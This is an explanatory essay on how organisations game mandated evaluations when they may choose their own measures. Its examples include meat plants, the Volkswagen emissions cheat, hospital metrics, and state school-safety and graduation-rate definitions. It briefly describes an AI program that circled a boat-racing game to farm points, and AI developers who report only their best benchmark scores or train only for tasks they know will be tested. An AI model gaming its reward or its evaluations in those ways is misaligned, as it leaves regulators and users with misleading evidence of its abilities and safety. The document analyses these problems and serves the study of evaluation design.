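# Gaming and proxy substitution when regulators require evaluations but leave the measures open

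## Requiring a test without saying what to measure

In 2002 the US Congress required every state that takes federal school money to let pupils transfer out of any "persistently dangerous" public school. The U.S. Code's *Unsafe school choice option* (2011) lets each state decide which schools those are, after consulting a sample of its school districts.

A mandated evaluation is an assessment of performance or safety that a law or regulator requires an organisation to carry out or undergo. Governments require them of schools, hospitals, banks, food plants, public agencies and, more recently, developers of artificial intelligence. Often the law does not specify what the organisation must measure, how to measure it, or what result is good enough. The organisation under assessment (the evaluated party) then makes these choices, and it has a stake in the outcome. It can pick a flattering measure,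 measure something easier in place of what legislators wanted to protect, or set a low bar. The problem is difficult because regulators also have serious reasons for leaving these choices open.

### Five choices in any evaluation

Somebody has to make five choices before an evaluation can run. The first is the construct, which is the thing the regulator cares about, such as school safety or the risk that an AI model helps someone build a weapon. The second is the measure, or metric, which is a defined procedure that turns the construct into a number or a verdict. The third is the pass mark, which is the value the measure must reach for the result to count as acceptable. AI developers often call it a threshold. The last two are the data or test conditions (which pupils, which weeks, which engine speeds) and the evaluator who does the work.

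Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, similarly describe AI evaluation as applying specific metrics to specified tasks over specific datasets. They also point out that the companies that build and sell AI are key players in designing the evaluations. They illustrate the gap between construct and measure with the bar exam. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed it, but passing the exam is different from being able to do a lawyer's job. A measure that captures only part of its construct is a proxy, and most of the measures that regulators use are proxies.

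A mandate can fix some of the five choices and leave the others open. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes in detail an example from American food safety. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture ordered meat and poultry plants to adopt the Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points system. Each plant must list the hazards at every stage of its process, find the "critical control points" where it can reduce them, and set a limit at each point.

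| Choice | Who makes it under the 1996 meat rule |
|---|---|
| Construct | The department wants safe food; each firm lists the hazards that threaten it |
| Measure | The firm picks the control points and the procedures for checking them |
| Pass mark | The firm sets the critical limit at each point |
| Data or test conditions | The firm decides how often to check |
| Evaluator | The firm checks itself and keeps records; government inspectors review the records and may take samples |

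For example, a plant that cooks hams might choose the oven as a control point, the temperature at the centre of the ham as its measure, and a specific temperature as its limit. It needs no advance approval for these choices, although inspectors can later find its plan inadequate.

The department also ran a second evaluation of the same plants in which it made nearly all the choices itself. It set standards for levels of *E. coli* and *Salmonella* and backed them with sampling and laboratory tests. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that the *Salmonella* standard exceeded the department's legal authority, partly because the samples picked up contamination that the meat already carried when it reached the plant. Even a laboratory test that the government had fixed in advance could therefore fail to measure how well the plant did its job.

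### Three styles of regulation, and the case for discretion

Coglianese and Lazer sort regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which the government intervenes. A regulator can prescribe conduct, by naming the equipment a firm must install or the steps it must follow. It can prescribe results, such as a limit on emissions, and let the firm decide how to achieve them. Or it can intervene at the planning stage, by requiring the firm to study its own risks and write a plan to control them, which Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation. Most such rules also require the firm to carry out the plan. The meat rule is an example, as is the US chemical safety rule of 1992, which followed the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. The chemical rule requires firms to analyse what could go wrong in each hazardous process and write procedures to guard against it. The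 loosest of Coglianese and Lazer's cases is from Massachusetts, where state regulations require users of toxic chemicals to show "a good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using less.

In their analysis, a regulator can work out good practice once and prescribe it if the firms in an industry are similar and use stable technology. If it can measure the harm cheaply, it can prescribe results. Management-based regulation fits best where neither condition holds, as with chemical accidents. No laboratory test can show that a plant handles chemicals safely, accidents are rare, and the 1992 rule covers more than 25,000 very different facilities.

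Much of the praise for flexible regulation is about a firm's freedom to choose how it meets a requirement, which is separate from freedom to choose how its performance is measured. A government emissions test, for example, lets a manufacturer design the engine as it likes but gives it no say in how the engine is judged. Management-based regulation gives firms a good deal of both freedoms, and rules that prescribe results can too. According to *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017), rules that prescribe results differ in how specific the required outcome is, how close it is to the regulator's real goal, how performance is determined, and who has to prove compliance. At the extreme, a rule consisting only of the words "operate safely" would prescribe a result but leave the firm every choice except the construct, safety.

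Regulators also leave the choice of measure to firms, mostly because firms know more. A firm's staff know which machine tends to fail and which shortcut the night shift takes, and a visiting inspector does not. Cases also differ. When the US Food and Drug Administration extended the hazard system to fruit juice, it observed that no two processors use the same ingredients, techniques and buildings. Technology changes too, so a measure that fits this year's process may not fit the one in use a few years later. The last reason is political: legislators can often agree on a word when they could never have agreed on its definition. Coglianese and Lazer leave this reason out of their analysis because they assume a government that wants the socially best result.

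The best argument for letting a firm choose the measure is that it knows more than the regulator, but that knowledge also helps it hide problems. Coglianese and Lazer note that a firm gains little by recording a hazard that inspectors would never have found, especially one that is expensive to fix. They also show why a firm might avoid looking for problems in the first place. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that a study of its own processes will reveal a change worth $1 million to it, and otherwise expects nothing. The study has an expected value of $100,000, so the firm will do it if it costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a problem on which the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million, the expected value drops to minus $100,000, and the firm would rather not do the study. Requiring the study helps only if the penalty for disobeying is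 large enough and the regulator can tell a thorough study from a token one.

The early record of the food rules gives some support to both sides. In 2000 and 2001 the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth, slightly under 1% of the total and perhaps not typical. It found significant violations in 44, and in 42 of those the plant's hazard analysis was incomplete. The Food and Drug Administration inspected fish processors once a year, and on about half of those visits the product line the inspector had chosen was not running, so the inspector could examine only paperwork. Yet *Salmonella* became rarer in the meat that the Department of Agriculture sampled, by 10% to 60% depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer warn that a before-and-after comparison cannot exclude other causes. Because the department did the sampling, the clearest sign that the plants improved comes from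 a measure they did not choose.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. He was writing about British monetary policy, where relationships estimated from past data had stopped holding once the authorities began to rely on them. The better-known wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

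Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, arrived at a similar law at about the same time. He wrote in 1976 that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it will be, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. Achievement tests were one of his examples. Campbell's law goes further than Goodhart's, because the teaching in schools may get worse as well as the scores becoming less informative.

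Both men described what happens to a measure that already exists. An evaluated party that chooses its own measure can act earlier, by comparing the possible measures and picking one on which it already does well, so it has no need to corrupt the number later.

### Gaming, selection and honest disagreement

Gaming means improving the reported result without a matching improvement in the construct. The clearest cases involve a measure set by someone else. For nearly seven years, Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to meet US limits while connected to laboratory monitors and to pollute at more than 40 times the standard on the road, according to Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*. Makers of truck engines had done much the same in the 1990s. The government's test for those engines covered more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque and averaged the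 results, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. The engines passed, then switched to a dirtier mode after some time on the road, and released more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides.

Firms can game a standard without breaking the law. In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017), Coglianese calls it "teaching to the test" when firms meet the letter of a standard in whatever way suits them best, at the expense of its purpose.

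An evaluated party that picks its own measure can game the evaluation without hidden software. It can choose among possible measures based on which gives the better result (metric selection), or replace a demanding measure with an easier one and report the result as if nothing had changed (proxy substitution). Both are harder to catch than hidden software because neither requires a false figure. An outsider can expose a rigged diesel car by driving it with a monitor on board and comparing the reading with the legal limit. But the result on a self-chosen measure may be entirely accurate, and the outsider does not have the result on the measure that the party passed over.

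Some choices of measure are also honest. Constructs such as safety have several reasonable definitions, and people acting in good faith will disagree about them. When South Carolina had to define "persistently dangerous" it hired a statistics expert, and the director of the state's school safety centre told Education Week (2002) that this was not a task "where you just pick a number". If a state leaves fist fights out of its count, its officials may want a low total, or they may believe that fights and danger are different problems, and the definition alone is not enough to tell which. Results from many evaluated parties are more informative, because honest disagreement should push some results up and others down, while choosing measures to look good pushes them all in the flattering direction. Even that test is imperfect, since the cheapest measure to collect may happen to be lenient, and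 a party may choose it to save money.

### Rules whose proxy departs from their purpose

Regulators also choose bad proxies, even when nobody is gaming anything at the outset. *The governance misspecification problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a legal rule relies unsuccessfully on a proxy term or metric. The idea comes from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that higher scores would go with winning. The program earned more points by driving in tight circles to collect the same bonuses repeatedly.

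The legal version starts with the rule "no vehicles in the park," which the philosopher H.L.A. Hart made famous. "Vehicle" is a proxy for some unstated purpose. If the purpose is to spare visitors from diesel fumes, the rule is overinclusive, because it also bans vehicles that emit none. If the purpose is to keep out loud music, the rule is underinclusive, because people can still carry in loudspeakers. Some mismatch is worth accepting. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but drivers and police can apply it far more easily than an instruction to drive safely.

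The mismatch can grow after the rule takes effect. In 1991 the US government restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined as machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, and between 1994 and 2000 the government raised the threshold six times, to 85,000 million. By then buyers could link cheap machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so the threshold no longer had much to do with keeping computing power from hostile states. The government kept the metric until 2006.

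Coglianese writes in The Regulatory Review that American regulators first tested air bags with dummies the size of an average adult man, and that bags that met the standard turned out to endanger children and smaller adults. Here the mistake was in the test conditions, the fourth of the five choices, and the government corrected it with a more sophisticated test.

As one remedy, the Institute for Law and AI proposes writing fewer proxies into law. Its model is the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute, which explicitly bans contracts in restraint of trade. That can work in antitrust because courts, which have no stake in the outcome, decide what the words cover. But someone must choose a measure before a mandated evaluation can start, and if the statute names none, the choice often falls to the evaluated party. The proxy then moves from the statute, where legislators and judges can read and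 amend it, to an internal plan that outsiders may never see. For example, the Massachusetts toxic-chemical plans are confidential. Voluntary promises carry the same risk. In 2023 seven leading AI companies promised to subject their models to "red teaming", which usually means attacking a system to find its flaws, but Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) point out in *The Law of Evaluation* that the commitments did not define the term.

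## Why the freedom to choose a measure raises the reported score

Economists have modelled two ways an evaluated party that picks its own measure can raise its score. It can report the best of several results, or put its effort into a narrow measure at the expense of whatever the measure leaves out. The models indicate roughly how large these effects can be and what makes them worse.

### Picking the best of several noisy measures

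Suppose a hospital's true quality is 70 on a scale of 0 to 100. Any single measure of it will be somewhat off, because it covers only some patients in some weeks. Assume the errors average zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, which puts about two-thirds of measures between 66 and 74. A hospital that commits to one measure before it sees the result will report 70 on average. If it tries ten measures and reports the highest, it will report about 76.2 on average.

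A hospital that reports the highest of ten measures will usually score higher than if it had been assigned one, even though its care is the same. Each measure is as likely to come out too high as too low, but the highest of ten is almost always one that came out too high. If k is the number of measures and s is the standard deviation of their errors, choosing the highest adds c(k) × s to the score on average, where c(k) depends only on k. Smith and Winkler (2006) studied this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, where a manager who always picks the project with the highest estimated value should expect it to fall short of the estimate. They give c(k) as 0.56, 1.16 and 1.54 for two, five and ten alternatives, and the same calculation gives 1.87 for twenty.

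The table applies these numbers to the hospital and adds a pass mark of 74, one standard deviation above the truth.

| Measures tried | c(k) | Average reported score | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 72.3 | 29% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 74.7 | 58% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 76.2 | 82% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 77.5 | 97% |

The last column follows from a formula in Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. If one measure stays below the pass mark with probability F, all k measures stay below it with probability F^k. Here F is 0.841, so with ten measures that probability is about 0.18, and a hospital that deserves to fail will pass about 82% of the time.

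Most of the gain comes from the first few extra measures, and a hospital can easily find that many. Three definitions of a complication, combined with two time periods and two rules for leaving out the sickest patients, give it twelve measures to choose from.

Candidates like these share data, so their errors tend to move together, which shrinks the gain from choosing among them. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two estimates that are each equally likely to come out high or low. If the two are independent, at least one will be high 75% of the time. If they always move together, the chance is 50%, the same as with one estimate. For the hospital, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors cuts the average report from 76.2 to about 74.4. Half the variance in each error is then common to all ten measures, so choosing among them gains nothing from it. The other half has a standard deviation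 of about 2.8 points, and selection adds 1.54 times that.

The hospital gains more if some measures are lenient. Suppose one of three measures reads a standard deviation too low on average, one is accurate, and one reads a standard deviation too high. Reporting the best of the three scores adds about 1.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.85 if all three measures were accurate on average. Luck accounts for 0.54 of the 1.2, according to Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction of a simulation error in their original paper, which gave 0.22. The rest comes from the leniency of the chosen measure. If the hospital uses the same measure next year, the gain from luck fades and the score drops, but the gain from leniency remains, so a regulator who sees a steadily high score on a self-chosen measure can't assume it is accurate.

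Selection also distorts comparisons. A hospital with a true quality of 73 that reports a single measure will look worse, on average, than the hospital at 70 that picks its best score from ten. The same arithmetic applies to an AI developer that privately tests several versions of a model and posts only the best score to a public leaderboard. A statistician can correct for selection only if the party discloses how many measures it tried.

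### Working towards the measure

So far the hospital's care has stayed the same. But people also change how they work once they know the measure, and the work can get worse while the score improves.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer and a worker who has several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Because the worker's attention is limited, rewarding one task draws attention away from the rest. Their main example was the US debate over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills tested.

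The model supports the opponents' argument. If important tasks are hard to measure and compete for the worker's time, the employer can do best by paying a fixed wage, even when it has a good measure of one task and the worker would respond strongly to a bonus. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for the tasks that compete with it.

Regulators rarely pay bonuses, but a good result can bring a licence or funding, or keep inspectors away. Organisations may have reason to game a measure even without these rewards. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, point out that teachers can have reasons to teach to the test even when their pay isn't tied to scores, because good scores suggest talent and may lead to a raise or a different class later.

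*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker 2002) models how much is lost when a measure is badly aimed, treating distortion as a property of the measure itself. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons 2001) gives a simple version with two tasks. Let a₁ and a₂ be a worker's effort on each task. The employer wants a high value of f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ but can observe only the measure, g₁a₁ + g₂a₂, and pays a bonus of b for each point on it. The worker's cost of effort is ½a₁² + ½a₂².

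The goal and the measure can then be drawn as two arrows, (f₁, f₂) and (g₁, g₂), with an angle θ between them. The worker's best response is to put b × g₁ into the first task and b × g₂ into the second, so the worker always works in the direction of the measure, and the bonus affects only how hard. If the employer picks the best possible bonus, the surplus (the value of the work minus the cost of the effort) is cos²θ times what it would be if the worker pursued the goal itself.

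Suppose the two tasks are treating patients quickly and treating them safely, and both matter equally, so the goal is (1, 1). Ideally, the staff put one unit of effort into each task, for a value of 2, a cost of 1 and a surplus of 1. A measure that counts only speed is (1, 0), which lies at 45 degrees to the goal. The staff then put one unit into speed and nothing into safety, for a value of 1 and a cost of ½, so the surplus is half the ideal. A measure that counts both tasks but gives speed double weight is (2, 1), which lies at about 18 degrees to the goal and achieves 90% of the ideal surplus.

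Both figures are for the best possible bonus. In this model, doubling that bonus reduces the surplus to zero, whatever the measure. A law that attaches very heavy consequences to a test result can therefore do harm even if the test is fairly good.

The model also predicts which measure the worker will choose. With a fixed bonus of b per point, the worker's gain from effort is ½b²(g₁² + g₂²). This depends on the length of the measure's arrow but not its direction, so the worker will want whichever measure rises fastest for a given effort. Given a choice between (1, 1), which matches the goal exactly, and (2, 0), which ignores safety but awards double points for speed, the worker takes (2, 0). With a bonus of 1 per point, the work then produces a value of 2 at a cost of 2, so there is no net gain.

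A regulator cannot prevent this just by checking whether a proposed measure has tracked the goal in the past. Gibbons, drawing on Baker's work, explains that a division's earnings and its company's share price may be highly correlated because the business cycle moves both. But a manager whose pay depends on earnings will ignore long-term investments, which show up only in the share price. Past correlation can come from things that nobody controls, so it doesn't necessarily show which actions a measure will encourage.

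Gibbons notes that this version of the model leaves out competition between tasks. When tasks compete, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a speed measure may also lead staff to spend less time on safety than they otherwise would have out of conscience. So the 50% figure may be optimistic.

### How far the goal can fall

Goodhart's law predicts that a measure will lose its value under pressure, but not by how much. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat a measure as the goal plus a discrepancy and examine what happens to the goal among cases where the measure is increasingly high.

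Pushing a measure up can affect the goal it represents in several ways. If the measure stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum, Goodhart's law does not apply. In the "benign" version of the law, the correlation between measure and goal fades among the top scorers, but the goal keeps rising. In the "weak" version the goal stalls below its maximum, and in the "strong" version it falls to its minimum.

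The outcome depends largely on how the discrepancy is distributed. If the goal and the discrepancy both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, the effect is benign. For example, if the two are unrelated and the goal has twice the variance of the discrepancy, about two-thirds of each extra point on a very high score reflects the goal. The hospitals with the highest scores would then be overrated but still better than average.

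The result is different if the discrepancy is heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous values are rare but far more common than on a bell curve. A very high score is then more likely to come from a huge discrepancy than from very high quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which large discrepancies also go with low quality, and the expected quality of the highest scorers falls towards zero. A factory whose accident rate is extremely low because its workers are afraid to report accidents would fit that pattern.

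The strong result comes from one specially built example, and all of these results describe what happens in the limit as scores become extreme. Majka and El-Mhamdi also say they did not model anyone trying to cheat the measure. An evaluated party that chooses its own measure has a reason to look for the one with the largest discrepancy in its favour, so a regulator should be slow to assume that its own case is benign.

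### Tests that cover only some of the tasks

*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, studies a version of the same problem in AI. It considers an evaluator who wants AI models to do well on every task that matters to society but knows about only some of those tasks. Developers often know about others because they build private tests. A developer that knows which tasks the evaluation covers will train for those and neglect the rest, much as the hospital neglected safety, even if no test question leaks into a model's training data.

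Truong and colleagues prove that a fixed, published set of tasks cannot be relied on to prevent this. Whatever scoring rule the evaluator uses, a task outside the set could matter enough to make the developer's best strategy bad for society.

They propose keeping the list secret and drawing tasks from it at random. The developer then has to train for whatever it thinks might come up. If it believes the evaluator knows as much as it does, it will prepare for tasks the evaluator has never heard of. They prove that the resulting shortfall is at most 4 × B × TV. B is the largest possible gap between two models' scores on any one task. TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how far the developer's expectations about the test differ from the real importance of the tasks. Because the shortfall can never exceed B, the bound is informative only when TV is below 0.25.

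Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because each round of testing reveals some tasks and the developer learns what the evaluator tends to ask. Drawing fewer tasks per round slows the learning but makes the scores noisier. Truong and colleagues simulated 200 rounds with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and an evaluator who knew about only four of the eight underlying skills. The shortfall kept growing when the evaluator never changed its tests, but rose and then shrank when the evaluator kept finding and filling gaps. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and updating rarely, which they say is how many benchmarks operate by default. The simulated developers behaved as the theory assumes, so the simulation checks the mathematics but provides little evidence about how real companies behave.

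The method also needs an outside evaluator to hold the list, and outsiders find a secret test harder to audit. If a law lets developers choose their own tests, they know what will come up and can leave out the tasks that only they know about.

### Why suspicious readers do not solve the problem

Readers could perhaps undo selection by assuming the worst about anything missing. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed how this works with a salesman who can withhold information about his product. Buyers expect whatever he withholds to be unfavourable. Sanford Grossman made a similar argument the same year.

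Suppose five chemical plants have safety scores of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. Everybody knows that each plant has a score, which it can keep secret but cannot lie about. If all five stay silent, the public assumes that each one scores 70, the average. The plants at 80 and 90 can do better by publishing, so they do. The average of the silent plants is now 60, so the plant at 70 publishes. That leaves an average of 55, so the plant at 60 publishes too. Only the plant at 50 stays silent, and everybody can work out its score. Economists call this unravelling.

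The same should happen with a choice of measures. If a regulator knows that a hospital has results on ten measures and sees only one, it should assume that the other nine are bad. The hospital would then be better off publishing all ten than selecting one.

But the argument fails if readers do not know which results exist. Suppose that half of all plants have never measured their safety, and the public cannot tell an untested plant from one that is hiding a bad score. If only the plants that scored 50 and 60 keep quiet, the silent plants would score about 66 on average, because most of them are untested plants of ordinary quality. The plants at 50 and 60 therefore do better by staying silent, and the unravelling stops at 70. This also gives some cover to a poor plant that prefers not to run the study at all, which Coglianese and Lazer predicted for a different reason.

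Readers of a self-chosen measure usually do not know how many other measures the party tried. They could mark down every score, but this penalises honest parties. If half of all hospitals try one measure and the other half try ten and report the best, scores are too high by about 3.1 points on average. Subtracting 3.1 points from every score would make the honest hospitals look 3.1 points worse than they are and the others 3.1 points better. The honest hospitals would then have a reason to try several measures and report the best as well.

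Readers must also be free to act on their suspicions. Parents may suspect that their state chose a narrow definition of a persistently dangerous school, but under the law on such schools, their suspicion does not give a child the right to transfer. If a regulator has to accept any pass on any reasonable measure, the hospital with a true quality of 70 can submit its best result out of ten, pass 82% of the time, and gain nothing by revealing the other nine.

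### When it still pays to let the party choose

A regulator that knows less than the firm can choose a bad measure, so leaving the choice to the regulator is not always better. Economists who study delegation compare the harm from the regulator's ignorance with the harm from the firm's bias.

Suppose the right safety limit for a food plant is a single number that varies between plants with a standard deviation of 5. The regulator knows only the average. Each plant knows its own number but would like to set its limit 3 points too low. Suppose also that the harm from a wrong limit equals the square of the error. If the regulator sets every plant's limit at the average, the average harm is 25. If the plants choose their own limits, the harm is 9, so discretion is better even though every plant sets its limit too low. If each plant set its limit 7 points too low, the harm would be 49, and the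 uniform limit would be better. Discretion does less harm as long as the plants' bias is smaller than the regulator's uncertainty about the right limit for each plant.

Food regulators had a case for discretion because when plants differ as much as juice processors do, a single measure will be wrong for many of them. A regulator can then tolerate a fair amount of bias in exchange for the plants' local knowledge. But the regulator usually cannot see how large the bias is, and it probably grows with the stakes, since a plant that would have to close after a bad result has a much stronger reason to choose a flattering measure than one that would lose nothing. Heavy penalties may be needed to make firms take an evaluation seriously, but they also weaken the case for letting firms design it.

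It also matters who inside the firm makes the choice. Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, model firms whose managers decide how to use resources when some kinds of performance are easier to measure than others. They find that firms do best by hiring managers whose own preferences lean towards the kinds that are hard to measure. A regulator cannot hire a company's staff, but by the same logic it should prefer that safety engineers choose the company's safety measures, rather than the people responsible for sales.

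## Definitions and pass marks chosen by American states for their schools

From 2002, a federal law required every American state to evaluate its schools but let each state choose many of its own measures. Outsiders later compared some of the results with measures the states had not chosen.

The No Child Left Behind Act, which President George W. Bush signed in January 2002, required states that took federal school money to test pupils in reading and mathematics every year from grade 3 to grade 8 (roughly ages 8 to 14) and once in high school. Schools had to make "adequate yearly progress" towards having every pupil "proficient" by the end of the 2013-14 school year. Each school had to meet its test targets both as a whole and for each group of pupils, such as those from low-income families. According to *Getting Honest About Grad Rates* (Hall, 2005), written for the Education Trust, which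 campaigns for poor and minority pupils, the targets rose at least once every three years. High schools also had to meet a goal for their graduation rate.

Schools that kept missing their targets faced increasingly heavy penalties. Their pupils gained the right to move to another public school. The Heritage Foundation's *School Choice and Supplemental Services* reports a government audit figure showing that only about 1% of those eligible did so in 2002-03. In the later stages, which the law called corrective action and restructuring, a school could lose its staff.

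Congress fixed the deadline and the penalties but left the states to choose most of the measures. Each state picked its own tests and decided which score counted as proficient. It set its own graduation goal, had wide latitude in calculating the graduation rate, and wrote its own definition of a persistently dangerous school. State officials had a reason to choose leniently, because lower standards meant fewer schools faced penalties.

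### "Persistently dangerous" schools

The Act's provision on dangerous schools was two sentences long. Federal officials added only a few suggestions and a requirement that states use "objective" data, according to Robelen (2003), in *States Report Few Schools As Dangerous*. In a survey by his newspaper, Education Week, 44 states and the District of Columbia said they had no persistently dangerous schools. The other six states had named 54, half of them in Philadelphia. Los Angeles, Chicago, Detroit and Miami had none.

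The national count soon fell. Five days after Robelen's article, the congressman chairing a House Committee on Education and the Workforce hearing, *Keeping Schools Safe* (2003), put it at 52 schools in six states. Education Week's *Chart* (2004) gave 38 schools in four states for 2003-04 and 26 schools in three states for 2004-05. The count most likely fell because Robelen counted early. Two states with schools on the list had told the newspaper that their findings were preliminary, and they are probably the two that dropped out of the count.

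Robelen describes the rules in California, New York and New Jersey. *IG Report Questions NCLB's Unsafe-Schools Option* (Maxwell, 2007) describes Ohio's. The table applies these rules to a school of 1,000 pupils.

| State | What the state counted | Number needed each year | Years in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Expulsions for any of nine offences, in a school that also had a firearms incident or violent crime | 10 | 3 |
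| New York | Weapons incidents | 30 | 2 |
| New Jersey (one of two routes) | Offences in the state's most violent category | 7 | 3 |
| Ohio | Victims of violent crime | 20 | 2 |

In 2007, the federal Education Department's inspector general pointed out that an Ohio school of this size could have four homicides and ten weapon seizures every year without qualifying for the label. A spokesman for New Jersey's education department told Robelen that a school in his state could have six manslaughters and avoid the label, because the rule required seven. Paul Vallas, who ran Philadelphia's schools, said he could get them off the list either by reducing violence or by moving the district to New York or California.

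California's rule had a further weakness. School administrators decide whom to expel, so a school could stay off the list by expelling fewer pupils without becoming any safer. At the House hearing, Representative Marilyn Musgrave described Banning High School, near Los Angeles, which California did not list even though officials had recorded 28 batteries, two assaults with a deadly weapon and three sex offences there in 2001-02.

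Schools and districts also supplied the data. Three schools in Camden, New Jersey, were on the list, while nearby Trenton and Newark, the state's largest city, had none. The president of Camden's school board said that Camden had "documented everything" and that many other schools had not. In Georgia, where no school met the state's definition, federal auditors found nothing wrong with the definition, according to Education Week (2005). But all three school districts they examined had failed to report some crimes to the state, so a strict definition would not have helped much there.

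State officials denied that they had intended to list no schools as "persistently dangerous." A California official said that the advisory committee met four times to write the definition and never meant to exclude every school. The label is also severe, and a reasonable person could reserve it for a handful of schools. Officials in New York and North Carolina were already planning to count more kinds of incident, which suggests that an empty list was not their only aim.

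The America First Policy Institute argues in *Effective Implementation of the Elementary and Secondary Schools Act's "Persistently Dangerous" Schools* that about four in five American pupils could be eligible to transfer under a "straightforward application" of the provision. By the end of the 2006-07 school year, the states had identified 46 of roughly 94,000 schools, about one in 2,000. The institute wants more school choice, so it has a stake in a broad definition, much as state officials had a stake in a narrow one.

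Good faith is a poor explanation for rules under which repeated homicides might not count, though it could explain a short list. Chester Finn, a former assistant education secretary, told Robelen that the definition was "too much in the control of those being measured".

Education Week's *IG Recommends New Definitions of 'Persistently Dangerous'* (2007) reproduces three changes that the inspector general recommended that year. States should count every violent incident, whether or not the school disciplined anyone for it, set thresholds at "reasonable levels" supported by objective data, and use the most recent year's data instead of requiring two or three bad years in a row. The first and third changes would have closed specific loopholes, but the second would have left the states to decide what was reasonable. None would have helped an honest district like Camden, which would still have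 looked worse than districts that kept poorer records.

### Graduation rates

States had some freedom in how they calculated graduation rates, although a graduation rate seems much harder to manipulate than a definition of danger, because a pupil either has a diploma or does not. The Act defined the rate as the percentage of students who graduate "with a regular diploma in the standard number of years". But states could propose another definition for federal approval, and even the Act's wording allowed some surprising calculations.

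Suppose 1,000 pupils start grade 9, the first year of high school. Four years later, 640 have a regular diploma. Another 20 earn one a year late, and 40 leave with an alternative certificate. Of the rest, 150 are known to have dropped out before the final year and 50 during it. The other 100 stopped turning up before the final year, and nobody recorded whether they changed schools or dropped out. The table shows the rate under four formulas. The first, a cohort rate, follows every pupil from the start. The second, the "leaver rate", was once used in 32 states (Zubrzycki, 2012, *States Gird to Report Revised Graduation Rates*).

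| Formula | Calculation | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort rate: pupils who graduate on time, as a share of all who started | 640 ÷ 1,000 | 64% |
| Leaver rate: diplomas, as a share of diplomas, certificates and known dropouts | 660 ÷ 900 | 73% |
| New Mexico: diplomas, as a share of pupils who reached the final year | 660 ÷ 750 | 88% |
| North Carolina: on-time diplomas, as a share of all diplomas | 640 ÷ 660 | 97% |

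North Carolina reported a graduation rate of 97% for 2002-03, when an independent estimate was 64%. The state's formula left out everyone who never graduated, so if half the pupils had dropped out and the other half had finished on time, it would have reported 100%. State officials defended the formula as consistent with the wording of the No Child Left Behind Act, which does not specify which pupils the percentage should be based on. Hall calls that reading unreasonable, which seems right, since a school could raise its rate by persuading its slowest pupils to leave.

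Hall took her independent estimates from the Cumulative Promotion Index, devised by Christopher Swanson of the Urban Institute, a research organisation. The index uses only enrolment and diploma counts. Swanson divides the number of pupils in grade 10 by the number in grade 9 the year before, does the same for grades 11 and 12, and divides the number of diplomas by the number of pupils in grade 12. He then multiplies the four ratios. Ratios of 0.85, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.90, for example, give an estimated graduation rate of about 65%.

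All 47 states that reported a rate gave a higher figure than the index did. The gap ranged from 1 percentage point in Idaho to 33 in North Carolina, with a median of 12. The gap was usually wider for minority pupils. For Native Americans in North Carolina, the state reported 96% and the index gave 34%.

Hall compared state figures for 2002-03 with index figures for 2000-01, though she argues that a state's true rate changes too slowly for the two-year difference to matter much. She also concedes that the index is not a true cohort rate, because it counts pupils instead of following individuals. Pupils who move away therefore lower the rate of the state they leave. Pupils who repeat grade 9 are counted twice in that grade, which puts the index below the share who eventually graduate. The index can also be wrong for small groups. Among black pupils in Rhode Island it gave 84%, 13 points above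 the state's own figure and 10 points above the index for all pupils in the state. Some of the typical 12-point gap may therefore come from the index.

The evidence from two states is better because they changed their own methods. Alaska had compared its graduates with the pupils still enrolled at the end of the final year, and reported a graduation rate of 85%. When it began counting dropouts from all four years, the rate fell to 67%, close to the index's 64%. Washington had reported 79%. Its officials realised this could not be right, because the 10% of the final-year class who had dropped out and the 11% who were staying for a further year made up the whole of the missing 21%, leaving out anybody who had dropped out earlier. Most school districts had been deleting those earlier dropouts from their records. The officials switched to an estimate that applied the current dropout rate in each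 grade, and reported 66%, against 63% on the index.

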